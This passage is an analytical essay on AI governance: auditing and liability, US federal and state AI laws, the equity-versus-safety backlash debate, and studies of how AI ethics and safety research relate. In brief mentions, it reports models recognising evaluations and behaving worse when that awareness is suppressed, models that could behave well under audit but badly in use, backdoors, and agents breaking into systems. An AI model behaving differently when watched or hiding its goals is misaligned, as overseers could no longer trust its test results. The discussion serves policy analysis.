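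This kind of access partly addresses evaluation awareness. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported finding patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the thought that a situation was artificial. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model behaved somewhat worse in certain tests. An auditor who could only send questions and read answers would not have found this.

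### Rules that do not depend on outsmarting the system

Ethics scholars also argue that governments can regulate the companies that build, sell and run these systems, so auditors don't have to be more capable than the systems themselves. A government can do this without understanding the products better than the companies do, just as a court can order a drug maker to compensate patients without knowing more chemistry than the company.

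Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, because the company must pay for the harm its system causes. The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and it has a fiftieth of the incentive it should have. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests letting courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, though nobody could sue after an extinction.

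Incident reporting requirements give regulators and other developers an early warning, and whistleblower protections let staff disclose what a company would rather hide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes both for frontier developers. Legal protection for independent researchers would stop companies from suing them or closing their accounts for testing products in good faith. This would help people who study discrimination as much as people who study loss of control.

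These measures require somebody to notice that something is wrong, though not to outwit a machine. New York's hiring law gives applicants no right to sue, and when *Null Compliance* appeared, its researchers knew of no complaint made under the law, probably because rejected applicants can't see what rejected them. A company's own staff would be in the same position if a machine hid its goals well. The measures are much stronger against the harms ethics scholars study most, such as wrongful arrests and refused loans, because the person harmed usually knows that she has lost something.

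### Outside auditors in 2026

Politicians and companies have begun to promise outside auditing for frontier AI. In 2026 Illinois took up SB 315, which calls for outside auditors. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits, but it makes the largest developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

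On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as a promise by the firms to "self-police". Companies cannot be taken to court for breaking the accord, whereas employers that ignored Local Law 144 risked a fine.

A binding law on frontier models should easily avoid one flaw in New York's law, which lets each company judge whether the law applies to it. The new law can define its scope by computing power and revenue, as California's does. A public register of reports, including unfavourable ones, would stop companies from publishing only good results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register for hiring audits too.

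Local Law 144 also lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer, but it may lose the next contract if it finds too much wrong. One auditing firm awarded passes, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, gives good experimental evidence that a different auditing arrangement works. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat usually chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported that pollution was just within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had a second team check their work by repeating some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully,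 and the factories cut their pollution.

A government could copy all of this for AI without knowing more about the models than their developers do. But the method relied on a second team that could take its own reading in the chimney and get the right answer. Repeat tests would also expose a dishonest audit of hiring software. With a frontier model, they would expose an auditor who misreported a test, but not a model that behaved well for both teams and could behave badly in use.

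## Whether equity goals provoked the backlash against AI safety rules

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had covered both biased software and models that might help someone build a weapon, and some people who worry most about the weapon blame the bias provisions for the revocation. They argue that Democrats loaded AI policy with racial equity and other progressive aims, and that Republicans came to see the whole subject as a left-wing cause and discarded the safety rules along with the rest.

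### Who makes the argument

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, gave the clearest version of the argument soon after the November 2024 election, in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. Ball thinks major risks from AI deserve serious scientific study, and that the Biden administration made such study harder by using every policy to advance every cause its party cared about.

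Ball's main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework discusses "systemic" bias in society at large, and advises companies to consult environmental groups and affected communities, among many others, before they use AI. Ball objects to federal officials and several state legislatures building policy on it, not to the existence of a rambling voluntary guide. He says this approach has "polarized a huge swath of Republicans against AI safety", so that some want to close the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials set up to test advanced models. He cites no poll or vote count to support this. Ball later worked in the Trump White House, where he helped to draft its AI Action Plan.

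Others had given similar warnings before the election. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, published in March 2024, Albergotti reported that the term had come to cover everything from extinction to the diversity of AI-generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky told him that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks lend fairly are different problems, so they need different names. Albergotti agreed and asked readers to imagine that the workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He thought that combining such tasks would expose all of them to "toxic political discourse".

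Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on AI bias were deliberately broadening the word to stop efforts to prevent extinction, but he gave no evidence of this. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, blamed people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion) who are good at navigating bureaucracies. Ball blames an administration, not a field of research, though the two overlap in Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House work on AI and civil rights in 2022 and is also a leading scholar of technology and society.

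All of them make a causal claim, and it has four parts:

1. Officials tied rules on AI to equity goals.
2. Opponents objected to that tie.
3. Safety rules fell because of the objection.
4. Without the tie, the safety rules would have survived.

### How officials joined safety and equity

The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It had no legal force. The first of its five principles is protection from unsafe or ineffective systems, and the second is protection from discrimination by algorithms, under which "systems should be used and designed in an equitable way". NIST's framework, published in January 2023, lists fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with safety and security. Congress had ordered the framework in a defence act that passed with large majorities from both parties, and legislators had named fairness and bias, as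 well as safety, among the properties NIST should define.

The order Biden signed on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Under the fourth, he cited the Blueprint, the NIST framework and an earlier order of his on racial equity.

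Biden's executive order mostly kept safety and equity separate. It defined a dangerous model by whether it could help non-experts make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Companies that trained the largest models had to tell the government about their safety tests, and that duty did not depend on equity. The two subjects did overlap in the definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, which listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of a flaw, along with unforeseen behaviour and misuse.

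Vice President Kamala Harris joined them more openly in a speech in London two days later. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. Ball cites her use of "existential" as proof that the administration could not tell one problem from another. She was questioning who gets to decide which harms count as grave, as ethics scholars also do, but her usage did make the term useless for anyone who wanted to talk about extinction.

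An essay in Tech Policy Press, which treats AI safety as a "siren song", explains why politicians link AI safety with equity goals. Governing means bringing interest groups together, and "safe AI" seems to suit both people worried about extinction and people worried about workers and civil rights. On this account, politicians made the link, and at least some writers on the ethics side distrusted it.

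Nelson defends the broad definition of safety. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined the safety of algorithms broadly, and that the British government changed the meaning when it limited its new institute to advanced AI. She is right about the companies but less convincing about the researchers. Albergotti found that people who studied bias had until recently seen themselves as working in a separate field, and the two literatures support his finding.

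### What opponents objected to

Conservatives did object to equity, though they usually objected to other things at the same time. *In the Name of ‘Safety’ and ‘Trust,’ Biden Embraces Global Technopanic*, an early response to Biden's order in *The New York Sun*, warns that government control of AI may be as much of a threat as AI itself.

Equity is much more prominent in The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024). But the article's example of what had gone wrong was the appointment of Paul Christiano as head of safety at the AI Safety Institute, and it objected to his link to effective altruism. Christiano had warned in 2022 that inoffensive chatbots would turn people against alignment research. The article did not distinguish the ideology of campaigners for racial equity from that of people who fear human extinction from AI.

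The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. After the election, a writer in The Blaze grouped the order's equity, climate, "algorithmic justice" and "AI safety" goals together and urged Trump to ban them all. *Initiative #7* (2025), by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that tracks censorship, lists the order among 57 attempts by the Biden administration to restrict speech.

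Trump's replacement order of 23 January 2025 calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. Nelson replied that agencies would be reviewing programmes "that are already helping people" (Fortune, 2025).

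Six months later Trump signed an order against "woke AI", *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", stretching the word "existential" at least as far as Harris did. One of his examples is a model that changed the race of the Founding Fathers in pictures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024. He defines DEI in AI broadly enough to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", terms that many ethics scholars routinely use.

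The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Their makers must aim for truth and "ideological neutrality", though they can meet the second demand partly by publishing the instructions they give their models. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. He said that day that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

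Trump also blamed equity, but for holding back AI, whereas Ball blames it for holding back safety. Brookings quotes Trump as saying of Biden's focus on equity that "you immediately knew that was the end of your [AI] development".

### What fell at the federal level, and what stayed

The duty to report safety tests ended when Biden's order was revoked in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with the AI Safety Institute, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted and asking them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework, according to Tech Policy Press.

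Ball's theory fits the July plan well, because the White House asked NIST to remove particular topics from the framework, including DEI, but not to abandon it. The theory fits the March instructions only if officials deleted "safety" because they associated it with topics like DEI. They may instead have disliked the word itself. The month before, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", and he discussed ideological bias in a separate passage.

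The AI Safety Institute survived, which doesn't fit a simple story of collapse. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it working on national-security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. MRC Free Speech America complained that they had merely rebranded it. So the administration kept some of the tests that safety advocates most wanted. This gives some support to Ball, who had argued, while declining to call it a prediction, that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. It also suggests that tying safety to equity did less damage than he feared, since Biden's equity language had not ended the testing.

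The federal documents don't show how much equity goals contributed to the backlash. Trump complained about ideology and barriers to innovation in the same paragraph of one order, and either complaint could have been enough to provoke it. Biden's authorship may also have been enough, since Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, on many subjects.

### Comparing the states

States offer a better comparison, because legislators have passed and rejected AI bills that differ widely in how much they address equity. Equity was the purpose of Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, which would have required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent catastrophes that very large models might cause. It mentioned equity mainly in a plan for a public computing cluster,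 as did its successor, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act deals with severe harm from frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers disclose risks and submit to independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

| Law or bill | Place of equity | Who opposed it | Main stated grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Central | Technology companies, business groups, some consumer advocates, xAI, the Justice Department | Cost, free speech, equal protection | Legislators replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect |
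| California SB 1047 (2024) | Marginal | AI companies, open-source developers, some academics | Harm to research and open models, liability, speculative dangers | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Marginal | Industry groups | Overlap with federal rules, a patchwork of state laws | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Marginal | Technology investors and an industry political fund | A patchwork of state laws, competition with China | Takes effect in January 2027 |
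| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Marginal | NewsTalk 600 KCOL names nobody | None reported there | Governor Pritzker signed it |

The failure of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in a state where Democrats hold every important office suggests that equity goals were not what provoked the backlash. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* describes opposition from academics, open-source developers and companies of all sizes, who complained about heavy safety requirements and harsh liability. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Fortune (2024) noted that the fight looked from outside like one between "doomers" and accelerationists, with civil rights far from the centre.

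The senator behind SB 1047 introduced SB 53 a year later, and it went to the same governor. The two bills had about the same equity content, but SB 53 put a lighter burden on companies. It mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it leaves out the liability that had alarmed developers. Less burdensome rules meet less resistance, which explains the two bills' different receptions better than any theory about ideology.

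### What happened in Colorado

At first, Colorado looks like the strongest evidence that equity goals provoked the backlash. The Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against the state's AI law on 24 April 2026, and one of its officials said that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal". According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never intervened in a case against a state's AI rules. Three weeks later, Colorado had a new law without the duty to prevent discrimination.

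But the objections about cost came first. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* recalls that companies, and even Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, said very soon after the law's passage that it went too far. Legislators had already postponed it from February to June 2026. Polis set up a working group in the autumn of 2025, and its recommendations shaped the replacement, SB 26-189. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes the sequence in the final weeks:

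1. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) presents the case as a clash between developers' free speech and the rule against discrimination.
2. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, under which the state would not enforce the law for the time being. No court ruled on whether it was constitutional.
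3. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The lawsuit probably hurried the legislators, who had failed to agree on changes the year before, but it did not create the demand for change. Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

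Cost and equity are hard to separate here because the equity provisions were the expensive ones. Legislators cut provisions that would have required companies to assess their systems, manage the risk of discrimination and report to the attorney general. They kept the rights to notice, to an explanation after a refusal, to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that violations can cost up to $20,000 each, although only the attorney general can sue.

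The replacement passed with broad support from both parties, which suggests that dropping the duty on discrimination won over some Republicans. Still, lawyers writing for Mondaq expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. Neither version addressed extinction, so Colorado's experience with an equity law offers little evidence about whether equity goals hurt safety laws.

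### Republican states

California, New York, Illinois and Colorado all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so the successful bills could have passed there even if every Republican had opposed them. Their passage therefore isn't evidence of whether dropping equity would win Republicans over. Testing that requires looking at states where Republicans hold power, and the evidence there is mixed.

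The charge that equity goals provoked the backlash is hardest to defend in Utah. A Republican legislator there proposed HB 286, which would have made AI companies report publicly how they test for severe risks and protect children. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026), written by a supporter of the bill, describes it as a simple transparency rule with nothing "woke" about it. The piece says that the White House nevertheless put more pressure on Utah than it had yet put on Colorado, New York or California. This was in February 2026, two months before the Justice Department went to court in Colorado. If the charge were right, a Republican White House should not have opposed a Republican bill with no equity goals.

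Texas provides some support for the charge that equity goals provoked the backlash. An early bill there resembled Colorado's and met strong resistance. Its Republican sponsor replaced it with a much narrower one, which bars AI built with the intent to discriminate and says that unequal results alone do not prove intent. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025. The new version also cost businesses less, so it is again hard to separate objections to equity goals from objections to cost.

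In March 2025, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on discrimination by high-risk AI. His stated reasons were the burden on businesses, especially small ones, and Virginia's existing laws against discrimination, though he had good political reason to call the bill woke.

### Other reasons for the backlash

Industry money is the most obvious rival explanation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) links the retreat from earlier AI rules to the influence technology executives had gained inside the federal government. In New York, an industry political fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he said his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". The fund targeted Bores because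 of the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models and contains hardly any equity provisions.

Competition with China is another explanation for the backlash. In *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, from December 2024, Askonas, a politics professor with good contacts among Republicans, ranked Washington's worries about AI for Timothy B. Lee. He put China first, AI and censorship second, and the economy third, with perhaps a few others before "AI safety". He also said that existential risk is "not very compelling" in Washington as a reason to act. His second item supports part of the charge against equity goals, since many conservatives regard content moderation and equity as the same project. But if China comes first, a safety rule that seems to slow American companies will face opposition whatever else it contains.

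Some opponents dislike the safety community itself. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a news report from that autumn, describes a series of such attacks on safety groups. The critics accused these groups of serving companies or rich donors, and their complaint did not concern equity.

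*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a post on a safety community forum, brings several of these causes together. It urges safety advocates to stop commenting on unrelated politics and argues that AI safety is already starting to look left-wing. Its main example is climate change. Environmentalists had a universal message, but the industries that stood to lose spent decades presenting the cause as left-wing, and the remedies (regulation and international agreements) already sounded like the left's. The post uses this example to argue for staying out of unrelated politics, but it is just as good an argument that doing so won't be enough, because the safety community also wants regulation and treaties, and AI companies also have money to lose.

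One commenter on the post thinks the safety community made the opposite mistake. The commenter says the community was so wary of the left that many of its members joined commercial labs and helped them race, when they could have opposed the race alongside people who already distrusted the companies.

### The civil-rights reply

Ethics scholars can answer that the equity provisions asked for little that was new. A bank that refuses loans because of race breaks the law whether or not software makes the decision. Biden's order largely supports this. He wrote of "unlawful discrimination" and of making sure that AI "complies with all Federal laws", and he said that new technology does not excuse anyone from existing duties. Ethics scholars can therefore argue that critics who call this a partisan agenda are treating the enforcement of the law as partisan.

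The reply works less well for Colorado. Since a 1971 Supreme Court case, American courts have let workers challenge hiring practices that hurt one racial group without good reason, even if nobody meant any harm. Colorado's legislators extended that idea by requiring software developers to prevent such results in advance, which federal law had not done. They also exempted software that discriminates to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The Justice Department argues that both features violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A court might have disagreed, but the new law came before any ruling.

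Existing law also offered less protection than it seemed to. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases about unintended unequal effects. An appeal to civil-rights law will not reassure an administration that wants to change that law. Youngkin had used the same point, that existing laws already cover AI, to argue that no new one was needed.

Conservatives and libertarians did not all support Trump's alternative. The EFF (2025), a civil-liberties group, called the order against "woke AI" "heavy-handed censorship" that would not make models more accurate. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, liked most of the AI Action Plan but feared government overreach in the order.

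### Whether dropping equity would have won votes

The other half of the ethics reply is that giving up equity would not have bought support for safety rules. That depends on how many opponents object to equity and to nothing else. Suppose a bill with both subjects in it needs 51 votes out of 100:

| | Votes |
|---|---|
| Support the bill | 42 |
| Oppose it only because of cost | 38 |
| Oppose it only because of equity | 8 |
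| Oppose it for both reasons | 12 |

Twenty members dislike the equity provisions, and a reporter who interviewed them would hear many complaints about "woke AI." But if the sponsor drops those provisions, she gains only the 8 members who had no other objection, which gives her 50 votes, one short of passage. If 5 of her original supporters backed the bill for its civil-rights protections and leave when those are dropped, she has 45. If 15 members had objected only to equity and 31 only to cost, dropping the equity provisions would have given her 57 votes and passed the bill, as long as her original supporters stayed.

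Nobody has counted these groups in a real legislature. The nearest thing to evidence is *Making a conservative case for alignment*, in which advocates who took the subject to conservative lawmakers report a warm reception when they kept their case separate from attempts to "make AI woke". But the lawmakers liked the idea of a large public research programme. Spending on research is much easier to support than a rule that a powerful industry opposes, so their enthusiasm does not mean they would have voted for SB 1047.

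Polls show little sign of a partisan backlash against safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about eight in ten Republicans and nearly nine in ten Democrats wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Pew found the same year that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. Voters may not mean the same thing by "safety" as people who fear extinction, and *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* mentions another study in which Americans cared more about lost jobs and deepfakes than about catastrophe. Politicians noticed the public's concern, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

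The hostility Ball describes is therefore found mostly among officials, donors and activists, and even they disagree. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* divides Trump's coalition into technology enthusiasts such as Musk and Andreessen, with allies like Senator Ted Cruz, and populists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, who distrust the industry. Equity goals can't explain why the two groups disagree about AI, since hardly anyone in either group speaks favorably of those goals.

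Strong evidence shows that officials put equity and safety in the same documents and that conservatives attacked them for it. The tie probably also made it easier for Trump to discard all of Biden's order at once and gave opponents of safety rules a slogan. There is much less reason to think safety rules would have survived without it, given the fate of SB 1047 and the pressure on Utah. The opportunity Ball described may still be open if the September 2026 accord between the White House and the AI companies leads to binding rules. But that accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, and those break-ins may have done more to change minds than any choice of words.

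Legislators can pursue both equity and safety through separate laws. In New York, for example, a city law covers biased hiring software and the state's RAISE Act covers frontier models. When the bills are separate, a legislator can vote for one and against the other, and everyone else can see which one she opposed.

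## Whether safety advocates describe AI ethics fairly

Several of the charges depend on a picture of who ethics scholars are. A critic who blames them for the wording of Biden's executive order, for example, has to assume that they share a programme for officials to adopt. Bristow and colleagues wrote down the popular picture in order to argue against it. They call it a caricature, and advise readers who are short of time to skip it and go straight to the rebuttal. According to the stereotype, people in AI ethics:

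- care mainly about social harms such as inequality, bias and the mistreatment of workers, which existing laws often fail to cover
- think that AI reflects and amplifies prejudices society already has, so that the root of the problem is social
- reject the excitement about recent progress in AI as unjustified
- believe that developers have a great deal of control over what their technology does, and should answer for it
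- reject effective altruism and longtermism.

Safety advocates' descriptions of AI ethics are each true of some scholars. Emily Bender rejects the hype about AI, and Gebru and Torres reject longtermism. But the descriptions poorly fit Alexandra Chouldechova's proof about risk scores, which doesn't depend on any view of hype or longtermism. The field's name adds to the confusion. Bristow and colleagues point out that longtermism is itself a view in moral philosophy, so both sides are arguing about ethics, and that people often take "AI ethics" to mean a short list of faults in models, such as bias.

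Two recent studies counted papers, so their results can be used to test safety advocates' claims about what ethics scholars study, whom they work with, and how they write about safety research.

### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in AI's ethics, fairness or security. Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers like this:

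1. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.
2. They asked a language model whether each paper's main subject really was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers.
3. For each paper, they divided the number of safety keywords by the number of keywords of both kinds. A paper with a score of 1 was purely about safety, a paper with a score of 0 was purely about ethics, and anything in between was mixed.
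4. They combined the scores of each author's papers and classified the authors in the same way.

Roytburg and Miller identified 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. If the two groups were about equal in size and people chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about half, so people work within their own field more often than chance would predict.

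The divide between the fields may be less stark than 83.1% suggests, because 51% of the regular authors in this network were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within the field. Those two figures produce exactly 83.1% overall if every author belongs to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned them to whichever side they leaned towards. Either way, the 83.1% figure treats the network as two separate camps.

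Roytburg and Miller also write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the result in the body of their study is about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking someone in safety to someone in ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide and arises because a few people write many papers with many colleagues.

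Another of their results fits the idea of a closed ethics camp even worse. Ethics scholars in this network are slightly closer to safety researchers than they are to one another. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field can reach each other, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. The cross-field figure is still below the 21.5% that random labels would give, so the two fields are more separate than chance would predict.

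### What the keywords can distort

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller added the language model to remove the false positives, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with it more than 90% of the time. But the model was used only to filter the collection, and papers were still classified as safety or ethics by keyword.

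This matters because both fields use some of the same words. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "AI regulation". A paper on why a bank's software refuses loans to Black applicants might match "racial bias", "algorithmic audit" and "explainability". It would score one third and count as mixed, even if it never mentions safety research. A paper on how governments could regulate a machine that threatens human extinction might also count as mixed, because it matches "existential risk" and "AI regulation".

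The study counts content moderation as both ethics and safety, with "hate speech" as an ethics keyword and "safety filters" as a safety keyword. Its instructions to the language model included, as an example of an AI safety paper, one on a new method to make language models less likely to generate harmful content. Safety advocates complain that people mistake this kind of work for safety, but the study counts it as safety.

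Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact, because researchers can read each other's work for years without writing a paper together, and co-authors may ignore the rest of each other's work. Finding out how the fields treat each other requires reading the papers.

### How often papers take on the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score AI safety and AI ethics papers. They published their study in March 2026, and a version revised later that year covers 3,555 papers, 19 of which had no full text online. The model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it treats the concerns of both fields as connected. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. They used a four-point scale because it has no middle value for the model to choose when it is unsure.

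| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26 papers) | 0.34% (6 papers) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24 papers) | 2.71% (48 papers) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21 papers) | 2.14% (38 papers) |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to it.

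The name "radical confrontation" sounds harsher than the marks that define it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as an effort to discredit the other side, but any paper that discusses the other field at length and rejects its approach gets the same pair of marks. One of their examples, Raji and colleagues' *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, disagrees seriously but without abuse, arguing that fears of losing control of AI take for granted that AI works.

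Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's marks by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 papers the model had first put into one of the three rare types, plus 100 drawn at random from the rest. The two researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two people would agree on half the papers by chance and actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

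Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own marks if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which is respectable, but these later figures don't measure independent agreement because the researchers had already read the model's reasons. Those reasons may have corrected real oversights, or they may just have been persuasive.

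The small numbers are another reason for caution. Only 32 papers are confrontational, and nobody checked more than 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers that the model called disengaged. If the model misjudged 1% of those 3,400, it missed about 34 papers, more than the number of confrontations it found. Three more confrontational papers on the safety side would reduce the ratio between the fields from more than four to one to less than three to one.

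The safety collection also contains papers unrelated to the dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew much of it from laboratories' websites, including those of Meta and Google. One paper they cite as an example of safety methods is about training image models more efficiently, and its co-authors include Yann LeCun, who denies that AI poses an existential risk. Papers like that make the safety side look less confrontational, because their topics gave no reason to mention ethics scholars. A fairer comparison counts only papers that refer to the other field, and among these, 5.5% of the ethics papers confront it, against 0.9% of the safety papers.

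### The asymmetry that Häggström reported

Häggström wrote in 2024, based on his reading of the literature, that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics scholars. The later count supports the direction of his claim: ethics papers are several times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, whether one compares all papers or only those that mention the other field.

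The same count is evidence against describing AI ethics as a mainly hostile field. Fewer than 2% of ethics papers confront safety research, as do about 6% of the ethics papers that mention it. A similar share of papers on each side try to connect the two fields: 4.8% of ethics papers that mention safety and 5.4% of safety papers that mention ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model record the position that each of the 163 rare papers took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements and 26% were endorsements with conditions. Only 1.36%, or about 17, were outright rejections. Nobody checked these labels against a person's judgment, and a model may miss polite contempt. But even if it missed four out of five rejections, rejections would still be a small minority.

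Conference papers are also calmer than other places where the two communities quarrel. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the quarrel to social media, conferences, preprints, the press, and public wagers between researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts and had no data on social media. Yudkowsky's snide remark about AI ethics, the main safety-side example that Häggström gives, was a tweet, as was Timnit Gebru's attack on Yoshua Bengio. A count of posts might show a smaller or larger asymmetry than the count of papers.

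Häggström's other evidence is that safety researchers rarely complain to him about what ethics scholars do. But he is mostly on the safety researchers' side, and people who ignore a field have no reason to complain about it. An imbalance in complaints also doesn't show who is to blame, because a group that feels it is losing money and attention will naturally complain more.

### What each field has to itself

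The charge that ethics work leaves out the largest stakes is accurate as a description of what most ethics scholars study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks and methods in the two collections and found that some belong almost entirely to one field:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Racial disparity, software that manages workers, people with no way to contest an automated decision, data collection without consent, environmental inequality | Catastrophe, hidden "backdoors" in models, self-improving agents, models that acquire goals of their own in training, written reasoning that doesn't match what the model does |
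| Methods | Involving affected people in design, testing fairness for combinations of groups, making institutions more open | Tracing the circuits inside a model, monitoring its written reasoning, imagining the world after artificial general intelligence |

The table also shows that safety advocates leave out nearly everything that happens to a person who loses a job or benefit because of a program's decision.

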